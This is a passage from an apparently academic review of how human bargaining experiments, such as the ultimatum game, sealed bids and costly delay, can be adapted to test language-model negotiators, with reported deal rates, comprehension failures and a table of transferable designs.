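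Results from human experiments are also sensitive to design choices that look equivalent. Fu and colleagues cite a comparison of three ways to make delay costly, in which people disagreed less often when delay shrank the sum being bargained over than under the other two methods. Experimenters comparing models with published human results should therefore copy the original method exactly.

The model can change between runs, as Sehgal and colleagues found when deal rates for GPT-5.1-chat-latest fell between batches. Qian and colleagues used dated versions of GPT-4o and Gemini, so other researchers know exactly which models they tested. But a company can withdraw a dated version, and Zhu and colleagues had to drop models that were no longer accessible. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using a downloadable model and keeping a copy.

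### Strangers, copies and labels

Experimenters usually keep participants anonymous so that friendship and reputation can't affect the results. In self-play, where a model bargains with a copy of itself, the two sides have no history together but share the same habits. This can make agreement easier or harder. GPT-4o's generous trades worked in Qian and colleagues' game because the other copies were generous too, though the paper warns that a tougher opponent could exploit this generosity. But two copies of Claude 4.5 Sonnet did worse than a mixed pair in Yao and colleagues' resource game.

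Cross-play, in which different models bargain with each other, helps show how much a result depends on this shared behaviour. In PieArena's cross-play without scaffolding, deal rates ranged from 78.9% for Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 to 96.5% for Grok-4.1-Fast.

A bargainer's beliefs about its opponent also matter, at least among people. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people divide points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal without the third. Some players were shown to the others as AI, although all were human. In groups with both labels, the players labelled as AI joined 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for the rest, and earned about 18% less.

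Fu and colleagues used a real AI opponent, based on a GPT model. Participants had up to three offers to divide 100 points, and delay reduced the value of a deal. People offered less to the AI than to other people, but took no longer to agree. They accepted unfair offers from the AI more readily when its earnings might go to another participant.

Breakdown rates from human pairs may therefore not apply when a person bargains with an agent. An experimenter can run a similar test on models by changing only the description of the opponent, for example from a person to a copy of the same model. If the breakdown rate changes, the description has affected the result.

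### Practice rounds as text

People often play ten or more rounds so they can learn the game. A model's parameters don't change as it plays, so it can learn from earlier rounds only if the software includes them in its input. The experimenter has to decide whether to include full transcripts, a summary or nothing.

The model can also copy from transcripts, as when pairs in the study by Yao and colleagues repeated poor divisions. To separate learning from copying, an experimenter can change the payoffs after the practice rounds so that the old deal is no longer good. An agent that has learned the game should look for a new deal, while one that is copying will repeat the old one.

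More text can also make a model less accurate. With scaffolding, the share of correct payoff calculations in PieArena fell from 80.0% to 56.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 80.6% to 62.5% for Grok-3-mini. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra notes and plans overloaded the models. Long transcripts of practice rounds could have the same effect.

Comprehension quizzes from human experiments are easy to adapt for language models. Fu and colleagues let people play only after they had answered every quiz question correctly. Models need a similar test, because a high deal rate doesn't show that they understand their payoffs. GPT-4.1 reached a deal in 96.5% of its multi-issue negotiations in PieArena without scaffolding, but only 5.4% of its payoff calculations were correct.

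### Subjects that have read the literature

Psychologists and economists prefer participants who don't know the experiment. A language model has probably read many descriptions of the ultimatum game, including the usual finding that people offer about 40%. If it also offers 40%, it may be repeating what it has read.

Qian and colleagues invented their trading game partly to avoid this problem. Two smaller models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, played it badly, and about 90% of their offers were to swap one chip for another. They may have done so because the game was unfamiliar, but there was no familiar version to compare it with.

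Measuring how a model's familiarity with a game affects its play requires two separate changes to the game. Suppose a model offers 40 points out of 100 in the ordinary ultimatum game. The experimenter can disguise the game as the sale of a desk without changing the payoffs. She can also keep the usual wording but give the responder 60 points for rejecting, so that any offer below 60 should fail. A model that bases its offer on the payoffs should offer about 40 in the disguised game and at least 60 in the altered one. A model that repeats the offers reported in the literature may still offer 40 in the altered game.

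The altered payoffs are clearer evidence than the disguised game, because a disguise can change what seems fair. Few buyers expect a shop to share half its profit with them, so a model could reasonably offer less in a sale than in an abstract game.

Changing the numbers also guards against accidental results. Shah and colleagues used a single pair of limits, and the median fitted centre of the buyers' offers was $225,000 for all four models. That was the seller's limit, which the buyers' instructions did not give. The buyers may just have chosen a round number below their own limit, and testing other pairs of limits would help show whether their offers follow the seller's limit.

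*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) uses a multi-round version of the sealed-bid game and draws new limits for every trial. In one set-up, the sellers' limits run from 1.20 to 2.10 and the buyers' from 2.10 to 3.00. Every buyer and seller could accept a fixed price of 2.10, so a low breakdown rate would be much less impressive here than in the original game.

### Which human designs carry over

The table sorts the main designs from human experiments by how well they work with language models. "Directly" means the experimenter can keep the structure of the game but should still use several prompts and a model version identified by date.

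| Human design | Use with models | What to change, or what it measures instead |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids with hidden limits | Directly | Draw new limits for each trial from overlapping ranges |
| A sum whose size only one side knows | Directly | Vary the possible sizes so that the best demand changes |
| Programmed stubborn opponents | Directly | Tell agents how common they are and what they demand |
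| Trades across several issues | Directly | Test whether agents can calculate their own payoffs |
| Ultimatum game | With changes | State the goal, and include games where rejecting pays more |
| Costly delay | With changes | Vary the discount factor and include a condition without one |
| Deadlines | With changes | Choose between a turn limit and a clock, and say whether agents can see the time |
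| Lottery tickets with unequal prizes | With changes | State whether agents should maximise tickets or money, or leave the goal open and report that |
| Mock lawsuit | With changes | Write a new case and control when agents learn their role |
| Practice over many rounds | With changes | Compare agents with and without a record of earlier rounds |
| Higher cash stakes | Measures something else | The response to a larger number in the prompt |
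| Payment after a real delay | Measures something else | The response to a described delay, since the model does not wait for money |
| Teams of friends or strangers | Measures something else | How a model plays a described relationship |
| First reactions to a famous game | Measures something else | Possibly memory of published results |
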